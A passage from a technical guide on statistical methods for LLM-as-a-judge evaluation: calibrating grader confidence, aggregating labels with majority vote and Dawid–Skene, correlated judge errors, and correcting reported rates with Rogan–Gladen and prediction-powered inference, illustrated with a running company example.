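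Confidence predicted correctness less well when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, with AUROC falling from 0.84 to 0.76. Without a reference text, every LLM judge assessing prose performed close to chance but was still confident. The company should therefore test its confidence threshold on its own outputs. With about 100 local labels, choosing the threshold by observed accuracy carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy compared with GPT-6. Using a cautious lower bound on accuracy instead reduced that risk to about 5%.

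### Whether a grader's uncertainty matches human disagreement

A low-confidence label may mean that the grader is likely to be wrong or that people would disagree about the output. Either can be true without the other. If 60% of people call a reply condescending and 40% don't, a grader can be certain, and correct, that most people find it condescending. Its 100% confidence would not reflect the 40% who disagree.

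A grader's confidence carries some information about how much people disagree. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each chatbot comparison in a set. On average, 90.2% of people chose the majority answer when the cascade gave a verdict, compared with 81.5% when it declined. The items it declined are therefore harder for people too, so the company should have more than one reviewer label such items where it can.

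In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can predict how people's labels will split. They used five datasets: one on hate speech, one on preferences between chatbot answers, and three on emotions in Reddit comments. Each provided 1,000 random items and up to 200 on which people were closely divided. They tried 60 setups, varying the model's size, its type of reasoning, whether the prompt included examples, and how the model expressed its prediction.

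Asking a model what share of people would choose a label captured human disagreement much better than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. The stated share tracked disagreement better in 95% of 120 matched comparisons. Repeated sampling usually predicted the majority label better, so it can help an evaluator find the most popular label while giving a poor estimate of how many people reject it.

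The study's main finding is that reasoning models, which developers train on problems with checkable answers such as mathematics, seldom came closer to the human split on the divided items than ordinary models of the same size. DeepSeek's reasoning models did so in only 18% of comparisons. In a small sample of explanations, those from the reasoning models usually relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while those from the ordinary models included people's different backgrounds.

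The reasoning models' disadvantage depends on how the ordinary models answered. When prompts contained no examples, the reasoning models did worse on average than ordinary models that reasoned step by step, on all five datasets. But on four of the five, they did better than ordinary models that answered immediately. The results are weak evidence that reasoning itself is harmful, and they may not hold for newer reasoning models.

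Inoshita and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about repeated runs in their April 2026 study of emotion labels. They ran each model ten times at each of four levels of randomness, producing 640,000 responses over two datasets. The models' answers varied only slightly more on comments where people disagreed. More randomness brought the answers closer to the human distribution, but they remained far from it at every level.

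The distance between human and model answers, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), was between 0.45 and 0.59 for the four general-purpose models and 0.30 for a small model trained on the same kind of human labels. Adjusting the general-purpose models' answers to fit some of the human data reduced the distance by 12% to 14% for three of them and slightly increased it for the fourth.

Human labels also helped in the study by Ni and colleagues, though less consistently. On most of the datasets, small models trained on thousands of these labels best predicted how annotators would split, but large models did better on hate-speech items that annotators disagreed on. For the question about condescending replies, the company should therefore estimate how much opinions vary from customers' answers, and use the grader's confidence mainly to choose which replies to show to more people.

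## Combining labels from several graders

The company in the running example could have several graders label every output and combine their labels. How much this helps depends on how accurate each grader is and how often the graders make the same mistakes.

### Majority vote

Majority vote takes whichever label most graders gave. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 90% of the time, rising to 98% with nine such graders. The Marquis de Condorcet made this argument about juries in 1785, and it remains the main reason for using a panel.

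Graders should get equal votes only if they are equally skilled. Suppose their errors are independent, good and bad outputs are equally common, and each grader is as likely to be right about a good output as about a bad one. The vote of a grader who is right with probability p should then have a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). A grader who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so the better grader should outvote two of the weaker ones but not three. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) notes that a suitably weighted vote is the best possible rule when errors are independent, but describes independence as implausible for LLM judges.

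### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene assumed that each item has an unknown true label and that each grader has an error table, which gives the probability that the grader assigns each label, given the true label. For yes-or-no labels, the grader's sensitivity and specificity determine the whole table.

Suppose one fifth of outputs are bad. Grader A has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, while B and C each have 0.70 and 0.90. A flags an output, and B and C do not. If their errors are independent, each label multiplies the odds that the output is bad:

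| Evidence | Multiply the odds by | Odds that the output is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Before any label | | 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 |
| A flags it | 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 | 4.5 |
| B passes it | 0.30 / 0.90 = 1/3 | 1.5 |
| C passes it | 0.30 / 0.90 = 1/3 | 0.5 |

Odds of 0.5 mean a 33% chance that the output is bad. The majority label, "good", is also the more likely one. For medical advice, though, a one-in-three chance of a false claim would justify a human check, and a reader who sees only the majority label wouldn't know about that risk.

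This calculation needs the graders' error rates. The company can estimate them from its calibration set, but Dawid and Skene's method also works without any reference labels. It alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating the error tables, a procedure called expectation–maximisation. The next table shows how it would work on an invented set of 10,000 outputs labelled by the same three graders:

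| Flagged by | Outputs | Majority label | Chance of bad after one round | Final chance of bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 886 | Bad | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| A and one other | 828 | Bad | 88% | 91% |
| A only | 486 | Good | 17% | 33% |
| B and C only | 174 | Bad | 63% | 56% |
| B or C alone | 1,452 | Good | 5% | 6% |
| Nobody | 6,174 | Good | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The procedure starts by treating the majority label as the truth, so 1,888 outputs count as bad. A flagged 1,714 of them and B flagged 1,474, so their initial sensitivity estimates are 0.91 and 0.78. The other 8,112 outputs give the specificity estimates in the same way. The second step uses these rates to recalculate each output's chance of being bad, as in the odds calculation above. For outputs that only A flagged, the chance rises from zero to 17%.

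In the next round, each of those 486 outputs counts as 0.17 of a bad output and 0.83 of a good one. B's estimated sensitivity falls to 0.74, and the estimated chance that each of these outputs is bad rises from 17% to 22%. The algorithm, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", takes many more rounds to settle at the graders' actual error rates and a chance of 33%.

With yes-or-no labels, the method needs at least three graders. Two graders produce three independent counts, but the model has five unknowns: the share of bad outputs and two error rates per grader. Three graders produce seven counts for seven unknowns, which is just enough to estimate the rates. No extra count remains for testing whether the graders' errors are independent.

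*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies when judges can rank models correctly without human scores. It shows that this is easier with two-level scoring than with more levels. In the paper's experiments, these rankings were robust on many datasets but not all.

### What happens when graders share errors

If B and C always give the same label, C's label adds no information beyond B's. The calculation should then stop at odds of 1.5, a 60% chance that the output is bad. Counting the same evidence twice reduced that chance to 33% and changed the more likely label from "bad" to "good".

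Majority vote also becomes less accurate when graders share errors. In this example, A alone is right on 94% of outputs, and the majority is right on 96% if all three graders make independent errors. If B and C always give the same label, they win every vote, and the majority is right on only 86%.

The Dawid–Skene model can give even worse results when the company has no reference labels. Under its independence assumption, two graders who always agree must both be perfect. It would therefore estimate that B and C never make mistakes and that A has a sensitivity of 0.59, although A is the best of the three. A small calibration set would reveal this error.

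Real graders' errors are usually partly correlated. As with repeated labels, N graders whose errors have an average correlation of ρ estimate the panel's average error rate as precisely as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent graders would. This formula measures redundancy and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

### Evidence that language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Some of this agreement is unsurprising because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but tempting answers still mislead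 a panel of graders.

Models from the same developer agreed more on wrong answers, and so did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for developer and architecture. In the group of 71 models, accuracy one standard deviation higher was associated with about 5 points more agreement on wrong answers, compared with about 2 points for having the same developer.

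Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. The more accurate the models were, the more similar they were to models of comparable accuracy from other developers. Similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. The researchers measured similarity with CAPA, which resembles kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two models' accuracy and also uses the probability that each model gives to every answer.

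Shared errors also bias a judge toward some models. Kim and colleagues used one model, the judge, as the answer key for others. This gave models less accurate than the judge too much credit, because their wrong answers counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. More accurate models got too little credit.

Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when nine judges marked free-form answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A panel of models similar to the one being graded would probably repeat this bias instead of averaging it out.

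### Panels of LLM judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. Three of the four datasets involved natural language inference, with 100 human labels per item, and the majority human label served as the truth. The last column below estimates how accurate the majority would be if the same judges made independent errors:

| Dataset | Independent judges the panel is worth | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent errors |
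|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Kohli identified the best single judge from the same 1,000 items per dataset used for the comparison, which gives that judge a small advantage, but not enough to explain its 6.5-point lead on SNLI. The company could run the same comparison on its calibration set and choose a single grader if the panel is no better.

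Adding judges brought little benefit. On MNLI, five judges were worth an average of 1.96 independent ones, and nine were worth 2.18. Using judges from different developers did not help either. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

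Unanimous verdicts were also wrong more often than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. With independent errors, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because people disagree on many of the items, but ambiguity is unlikely to be the main cause of the correlation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

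Newer models show a similar pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on 400 pairs of answers from a version of RewardBench:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation of errors | Independent judges the panel is worth | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
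| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

An evaluator shouldn't choose a panel only by how many independent judges it is equivalent to, because the most accurate panel was equivalent to the fewest. Adding weak judges that make different errors adds independent information, but a simple majority vote may use it badly. Hossain and colleagues write in their introduction that mixing strong and weak models gave the highest majority accuracy, but this was true only on their other dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. Combining the three strongest models raised accuracy about one point above their average, but the gain would have been six points if their errors had been independent.

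Mistakes in the reference labels may have inflated the correlation of 0.56. When a reference label is wrong, all the accurate judges appear to make the same error. If each judge were wrong on 5% of pairs, independently of the others, and 3% of the reference labels were wrong, the measured correlation would be about 0.33 rather than zero. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed the correlation among ten open-weight judges, but those judges already made so many errors that a few wrong labels would have little effect. Kohli avoided the newer version of RewardBench, which Hossain and colleagues used, because language models had helped produce some of its reference labels.

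Shared errors can also make a comparison between two systems look more certain than it is. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs, there are 1,000 votes but only 100 independent items. Hossain and colleagues drew many sets of 100 pairs from one category of the benchmark. In 28% of the sets, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference, but a test that treated each pair as one observation did not. The share was 22% in a second category and at most 2% in two others. The company should therefore calculate its margins of error from the number of outputs, however many graders label each one.

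### Trying to correct for shared errors

Methods more elaborate than majority vote have helped little so far. In Kohli's tests, the Dawid–Skene method scored 70.7% on MNLI, compared with 72.0% for majority vote. Neither Dawid–Skene nor weighting judges by accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the judges' errors were independent.

Other methods model the dependence directly. *CARE* (2026) assumes that hidden factors, such as a preference for long or formal answers, influence all the judges, and tries to separate these factors from quality. Kohli cites this approach as reducing error by up to 25%. Hossain and colleagues tested two methods. One gives less weight to agreement among judges with correlated errors. The other counts only support from outside a group of judges with a known weakness, and it improved results by 2 to 5 points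 when the researchers had created the weakness artificially. Neither method beat a plain majority vote on any of eight factual datasets.

The company would probably gain more from graders that work in different ways. For coding answers, running the code can reveal mistakes that several language models miss when they read it. But a different kind of grader may still make the same mistakes. LLM judges shared nearly all the confident errors of JEV, the commercial grader described earlier, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also found correlated errors in a similar grader from another vendor. The paper lists shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human reviewers as possible causes, but could not separate them.

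### Graders who differ in severity

Graders who give numerical scores can also differ in how strict they are. Averaging raw scores then penalises any output that happened to get a strict grader. Item response theory can correct for this. It comes from educational testing, where it estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same answers.

For scores on an ordered scale, one common version is the graded response model:

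P(score of k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k))).

Here θ is the output's hidden quality, β_k is the grader's threshold for giving a score of at least k, and α is how sharply the grader distinguishes good outputs from bad. Suppose an output has a quality of 0.5 and two graders both have α = 2. A lenient grader whose threshold for a 4 is 0 will give at least a 4 with probability 0.73. A strict grader whose threshold is 1 will do so with probability 0.27. The model can account for this difference through the graders' thresholds and estimate a single quality for the output. The regression described earlier also adjusts for generosity, but α allows for one grader's scores being more informative than another's.

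*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to test judges rather than combine their labels. Each judge received four versions of its prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. Each version had its own α and thresholds, but the outputs' quality stayed the same, so any change in the fitted values came from the changes to the prompt.

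Seven judges scored summaries on four criteria. A judge passed on a criterion if the spread of quality among outputs with the same score varied by less than 10% between prompts, and if more than 70% of the variance in estimated quality reflected real differences between outputs. Only 9 of the 28 pairs of judge and criterion passed. GPT-4o passed on relevance, consistency and fluency but failed on coherence. Four prompt versions give only a rough measure of variation, so results close to the 10% limit are weak evidence either way.

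Choi and colleagues then compared the judges' quality estimates with people's. If the two sets of estimates have a similar range but a large distance between them, they take this as a sign that the judge is more lenient or strict than people. This test could miss some lenient judges, because the model assumes that quality averages about zero for every judge. If an evaluator fits the model to one judge at a time, leniency mostly shifts that judge's thresholds and barely changes the quality estimates. To compare severity, the company should have its graders score the same outputs and fit one model to all the graders' scores.

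### When an item has no single true label

All these methods assume that each item has one true label or one true level of quality. That assumption suits questions of fact, but when the goal is to measure the spread of opinion, it makes the methods treat minority views as grader errors.

Suppose seven customers judge whether 100 support replies are condescending. All seven object to 10 rude replies, two of them also object to 40 blunt ones, and nobody objects to the other 50. The Dawid–Skene model would estimate that 10% of the replies are condescending and would treat the two customers' objections to 40 of the 90 remaining replies as errors. Their objections would then count for less on other replies too. Yet 29% of the customers found each blunt reply condescending, and the average across all 100 replies was 21%.

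Preference data raise the same problem. Jha found comparisons in which two experts both chose one answer and two crowd workers both chose the other. A model that assumes each comparison has one true label has to treat either the experts or the crowd workers as mistaken.

Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, respond by keeping the model's uncertainty instead of reducing it to a single label. Their method estimates error tables in the same way as Dawid and Skene's but gives each item an expected credit:

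credit = Σ P(level c | labels) × v(c),

where v(c) is the value of each level, such as 0 for incorrect, 0.5 for partly correct and 1 for correct. In the example with graders A, B and C, a 33% chance of being bad gives the output a credit of 0.67, whereas a majority vote would give it 1. A system's score is the average credit of its outputs.

STABLEVAL is designed to produce rankings that stay the same when some reviewers drop out. Removing one reviewer can flip a majority label but usually changes an expected credit by less. Bonagiri and colleagues tested this by removing reviewers at random and comparing the new ranking with the original. In MT-Bench, 65 people had judged answers from six models and agreed unanimously on only 16.6% of them. On this dataset, STABLEVAL gave the most stable rankings and majority vote the least stable.

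On two other datasets, every method ranked the systems with perfect stability, but each dataset had only two systems, which makes a stable ranking easy to achieve. On a small medical dataset, STABLEVAL was slightly less stable than majority vote. In simulations with known answers, STABLEVAL was more accurate than majority vote, but choosing the most likely label by the Dawid–Skene method was more accurate still. A stable ranking can also be wrong. For example, listing the systems alphabetically would give the same order whoever the reviewers were.

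STABLEVAL still assumes one true level per item, so its credits measure uncertainty about that level, not how many people hold each view. Suppose half of all outputs are bad and each reviewer has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80. If 6 of 10 reviewers flag an output, the model gives a 94% chance that it is bad. If 30 of 50 flag it, the chance exceeds 99.999%, even though the share who disagree is still 40%. In the example with seven customers, STABLEVAL would give the blunt replies almost full credit, much as majority vote does. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that such models can obscure genuine minority views, and that they may fail when reviewers influence one another or share biases.

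## Correcting a reported score for grader error

If a panel of graders shares a bias, combining their labels leaves the bias in the final score. An evaluator who has measured a grader's error rates can correct the score for them. In the running example, the company wants to know how many outputs actually contain a false claim. The grader flags 180 of the 1,000 coding answers, 120 of the 600 support replies and 120 of the 400 medical answers, or 21% of all outputs.

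### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The first section showed how the flagged rate depends on sensitivity, specificity and θ, the true share of bad outputs. Solving that equation for θ gives

θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator is the share of outputs the grader flagged minus the share it would flag if every output were good. The denominator, called Youden's J, is the rate at which the grader flags bad outputs minus the rate at which it flags good ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags both equally often.

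For coding answers, the correction gives (0.18 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.85, or 15.3%. The other categories work the same way:

| Category | Flagged | Youden's J | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 18.0% | 0.85 | 15.3% | 9–21% |
| Support | 20.0% | 0.60 | 16.7% | 5–29% |
| Medical advice | 30.0% | 0.40 | 25.0% | 1–49% |
| All 2,000 outputs | 21.0% | | 17.6% | 11–24% |

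Using the pooled sensitivity of 0.72 and specificity of 0.89 for all 2,000 outputs would give a corrected rate of 15.6% instead of 17.6%. The grader wrongly flags good outputs most often in medical advice, which makes up a third of the calibration set but only a fifth of the outputs. The pooled figures therefore imply that the grader wrongly flags 11.5% of good outputs, while the category figures imply about 9%, so the pooled correction subtracts too much.

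The same method works for more than two labels. In a conference poster, Lee and colleagues replace sensitivity and specificity with a table giving the probability of each grader label for each true label, and invert that table. They also recommend correcting separately within groups, such as short and long responses, if the judge's error rates differ between them.

### The interval around a corrected rate

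The usual margin of error for a flagged rate of 21% in 2,000 outputs is 1.8 points, but that allows only for the choice of outputs. The company also estimated sensitivity and specificity from a small sample, and the interval has to include this uncertainty. With n graded outputs, and m₁ bad and m₀ good outputs in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ f(1 − f)/n + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ] / J²,

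where f is the flagged rate, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. The intervals in the table are the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments to the counts and to the interval's centre, which make it more accurate when the calibration set is small.

In their simulations, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, with 1,000 graded outputs and 200 calibration labels. An ordinary interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the errors cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

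The company's interval is wide mainly because the company has few human labels. Nearly four fifths of the variance comes from the calibration set, so grading more outputs without adding human labels would narrow the interval only a little.

Dividing by J² makes the corrected rate less precise when the grader is weak. At the same flagged rate, with the same uncertainty in the numerator, halving J doubles the margin of error. The correction can also produce impossible rates. If the grader had flagged 15% of the medical answers, below its false alarm rate of 20%, the corrected rate would be −12.5%. An evaluator would report zero, but a negative rate mostly shows that the grader's error rates are imprecise or no longer apply.

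Correction can make an estimate worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites work from 2003 showing that the corrected rate can have a larger average squared error than the raw rate. This happens when the raw rate is only slightly biased and the correction adds a lot of noise.

The company could also ignore the grader and use only its 300 human labels. For coding answers, this would give a margin of error of 7.8 points, compared with 6.0 for the corrected score, so using the grader helps. For medical answers, the margin would be 8.5 points, compared with 24 for the corrected score, so using the grader makes the estimate much less precise.

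Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than using the same number of human labels directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85, even if the number of graded outputs is unlimited and half are bad. At 0.90, the correction is more precise only when between 17% and 83% of outputs are bad. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

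They also propose a rule for choosing how many good and bad outputs go into the calibration set. For the company's coding answers, the rule gives about 76 good and 24 bad. The random sample contained 80 and 20, so the company would gain little by changing it. Changing it would also be difficult, because nobody knows which outputs are bad until a reviewer has checked them.

### Prediction-powered inference

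The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the human labels only to measure the grader. It ignores the direct evidence they contain about how common false claims are. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses that evidence by adding the average difference between human and grader labels to the grader's rate:

estimate = grader's rate on all outputs + average of (human label − grader label) on the calibration set.

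In the coding calibration set, reviewers flagged 20 outputs and the grader flagged 22, so the average difference is −0.02. The estimate is 18% − 2% = 16%. The same calculation gives 18% for support and 25% for medical advice.

A tuned version, PPI++, controls how much the estimate relies on the grader:

estimate = human rate on the calibration set + λ × (grader's rate on all outputs − grader's rate on the calibration set).

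Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. With yes-or-no labels, the best λ is close to the share of flagged outputs that are bad minus the share of passed outputs that are bad. This is 0.79 for coding (18/22 − 2/78), 0.56 for support and 0.36 for medical advice, so the method relies less on the grader where the grader is worse. For coding, the resulting estimate is 16.8%, the same as if 18 in 22 of all flagged answers and 2 in 78 of all passed ones contained a false claim.

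| Method, applied by category | Estimated rate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's flags, uncorrected | 21.0% | 1.8, ignoring grader error |
| Human labels alone | 21.0% | 4.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 17.6% | 6.7 |
| PPI | 18.4% | 4.2 |
| PPI++ | 19.1% | 3.6 |

The first two estimates match by coincidence. The margins are calculated as if the calibration outputs were separate from the 2,000. Allowing for the overlap would reduce the Rogan–Gladen margin to about 5.5 points and the PPI margin to 3.9, but would not change the order of the methods.

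The order agrees with the theory in the January 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues, who prove that, in large samples, PPI always has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. For yes-or-no labels, the best-tuned PPI++ has the lowest variance any standard method can achieve. So does maximum likelihood, which chooses the true rate, sensitivity and specificity that best fit all the data together.

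In their simulations, with 2,000 outputs and 20 to 200 human labels, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.60, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They used 10% of the votes in each comparison for calibration and repeated this over 1,000 random splits. The 90% intervals for the win rate had these average widths:

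| Method | Average width of the interval (points) |
|---|---|
| PPI++ and maximum likelihood | 27–30 |
| PPI | 35–44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 |

An interval 76 points wide is almost useless for a win rate. The best methods did not do well either. Each calibration set had only 41 to 49 human votes, and by the usual formula those votes alone would give an interval 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, seem to have added nothing useful. Their J values were between 0.14 and 0.46, and tuning λ on so few labels adds some noise.

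PPI also works for scores on a scale. An evaluator can replace every 3 from the judge with the average human score for outputs that the judge scored 3, and do the same for every other score. Chen and colleagues found that this gave narrower intervals than PPI++ when the true score did not change by the same amount with each one-point rise in the judge's score.

### When the new outputs differ from the calibration set

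PPI's greater precision depends on the calibration set having the same share of bad outputs as the outputs being scored. Suppose the company reuses its coding calibration set, in which 20% of answers are bad, in a later month when 40% are bad. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity have not changed, the grader will flag 39% of the new answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the correct share, 40%. PPI gives 37% and PPI++ gives 33%, because PPI++ relies more on the old human labels.

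Lee and colleagues show the same problem in simulations. They prefer Rogan–Gladen because calibration sets are often old and new outputs may be better or worse. They disagree with Chen and colleagues mostly about whether the calibration set can be assumed to represent the new outputs. PPI++ is the better choice if the company draws a fresh random calibration set from the outputs it wants to score. If it has to reuse an old set, Rogan–Gladen is safer, provided the grader's error rates haven't changed.

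That condition often fails. If the new coding answers contain subtler mistakes and the grader's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.70, the grader will flag 18% of answers when 20% are bad. Rogan–Gladen will estimate 15% and PPI 16%. Neither method can detect the change without new human labels.

### Error rates known only within bounds

Maximum likelihood can give unrealistic error rates when there are few human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* prevents this by restricting sensitivity and the false alarm rate (1 − specificity) to plausible ranges, then finding the values of these two rates and the true rate that best fit the data.

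The ranges come from the calibration set. The method starts by treating every sensitivity from 0 to 1 as equally likely, updates this with the human labels, and keeps the middle 75% of the resulting distribution. For the company's medical answers, the grader caught 15 of 25 false claims and wrongly flagged 15 of 75 good answers. The method therefore restricts sensitivity to between about 0.49 and 0.70, and the false alarm rate to between about 0.15 and 0.26. With a flagged rate of 30%, these ranges alone limit the true rate to between about 9% and 44%. The method then uses the likelihood of the human labels to find the best value for the true rate.

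Narrow ranges reduce random variation but can introduce bias. If the company fixed the medical grader's specificity at 0.85 when it was really 0.80, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would be 33% instead of 25%, and more data would not remove that error. The paper shows that fixing the error rates at slightly wrong values can still help when there are few labels, because the reduction in variance outweighs the bias. With enough labels, the unrestricted method is better.

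Mistakes about the false alarm rate matter most when bad outputs are rare. If 10% of outputs are bad, a one-point error in the false alarm rate changes the estimate nine times as much as a one-point error in sensitivity, because there are nine times as many good outputs as bad ones.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, the restricted method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the effect of having 10% more human labels. Estimating error rates separately for each level of judge confidence increased the largest reduction to about 30%. Both gains were greatest when labels were scarce. The paper's theory does not fully cover these experiments, because it analyses fixed error rates, whereas the ranges in the experiments were calculated from the same human labels that go into the likelihood. Ranges based on independent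 evidence, such as an earlier audit of the same grader version, would add new information.

### Comparing two models

When a grader has the same error rates on two models, the raw difference between their scores equals the true difference multiplied by J. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, explains that this raw difference is too small but has the right sign. An evaluator who only wants to know which model is better therefore does not need to correct the scores.

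Unequal error rates can create a difference where none exists. Suppose 20% of outputs from each of two models are bad, and the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 on both. Its specificity is 0.95 on model A but 0.85 on model B. It will flag 22% of A's outputs and 30% of B's:

| | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Flagged rate | 22% | 30% | 8 points |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 20% | 29.4% | 9.4 points |
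| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 20% | 20% | 0 |

The shared correction makes the comparison worse because it divides the false difference by J.

Much smaller differences in error rates can matter when the models are close. In an example from Schultzberg, a new version of a customer-support system raises the true share of good replies by 2 points, to 65%. The judge accepts 90% of good replies from the old version but only 87% from the new one, and rejects 95% of bad replies from both. As a result, the measured share of good replies falls by 0.25 points. A judge that gives higher scores to its own model family's writing could produce this kind of gap in error rates.

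Fiedler tested shared and separate calibration on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, where the correct answers are known. The study compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. A positive number in this table means that Gemma was more accurate, and all the figures are percentage points:

| Subject and judge | True difference | Uncorrected | Rogan–Gladen, shared | Rogan–Gladen, separate | PPI++, separate |
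|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

In biology, the raw scores and the shared correction both ranked the wrong model higher, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections avoided false confidence, but their intervals were about 100 points wide. PPI++ identified the right model but greatly overstated its lead. PPI++ relies mostly on the human-labelled questions when a judge is weak, so it may have overstated the lead because those questions favoured Gemma more than the others did.

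Fiedler recommends calculating J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before trusting a comparison. These checks clearly showed a problem in biology, where Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. They were less useful in maths, where the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The shared correction still produced a significant lead for Qwen in maths when the models were almost equal.

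A small calibration set can easily miss a difference in specificity between models that is large enough to matter. With 80 good outputs from each model and a specificity near 0.95, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 7 points. If a fifth of outputs are bad and J is 0.85, an undetected difference of that size would shift a shared correction by about 6 points. The company should therefore have reviewers label outputs from both models and correct each model with its own labels. PPI++ does not remove the need for separate labels. Fiedler shows that adapting it to use one calibration set for several models turns it into the Rogan–Gladen correction.

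### Errors in the human labels

All these methods estimate how often the human reviewers would flag an output, so the corrected rate still includes any mistakes the reviewers make. Suppose the company's reviewers miss 5% of false claims and wrongly flag 5% of good outputs. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula again with the reviewers' error rates lowers the overall estimate from 17.6% to (0.176 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90, or about 14%. This second correction is as large as the first, even though the reviewers are right 95% of the time.

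To measure the reviewers' error rates, the company would need a more reliable source, such as a specialist panel or documentation.

Human errors also weaken Rogan–Gladen's main advantage, which is that it still works when the share of bad outputs changes. In the earlier example of a perfect grader and a reviewer who wrongly flags 5% of good outputs, the grader's measured sensitivity was 69% when 10% of outputs were bad. If 50% were bad, it would be 95%, because false alarms would make up a much smaller share of the reviewer's flags. A sensitivity measured on one set can therefore be wrong for another, even if the grader and the reviewer haven't changed. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, from October 2026, lists errors in human labels among the problems that its analysis does not fully cover.

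### How many human labels a grader can save

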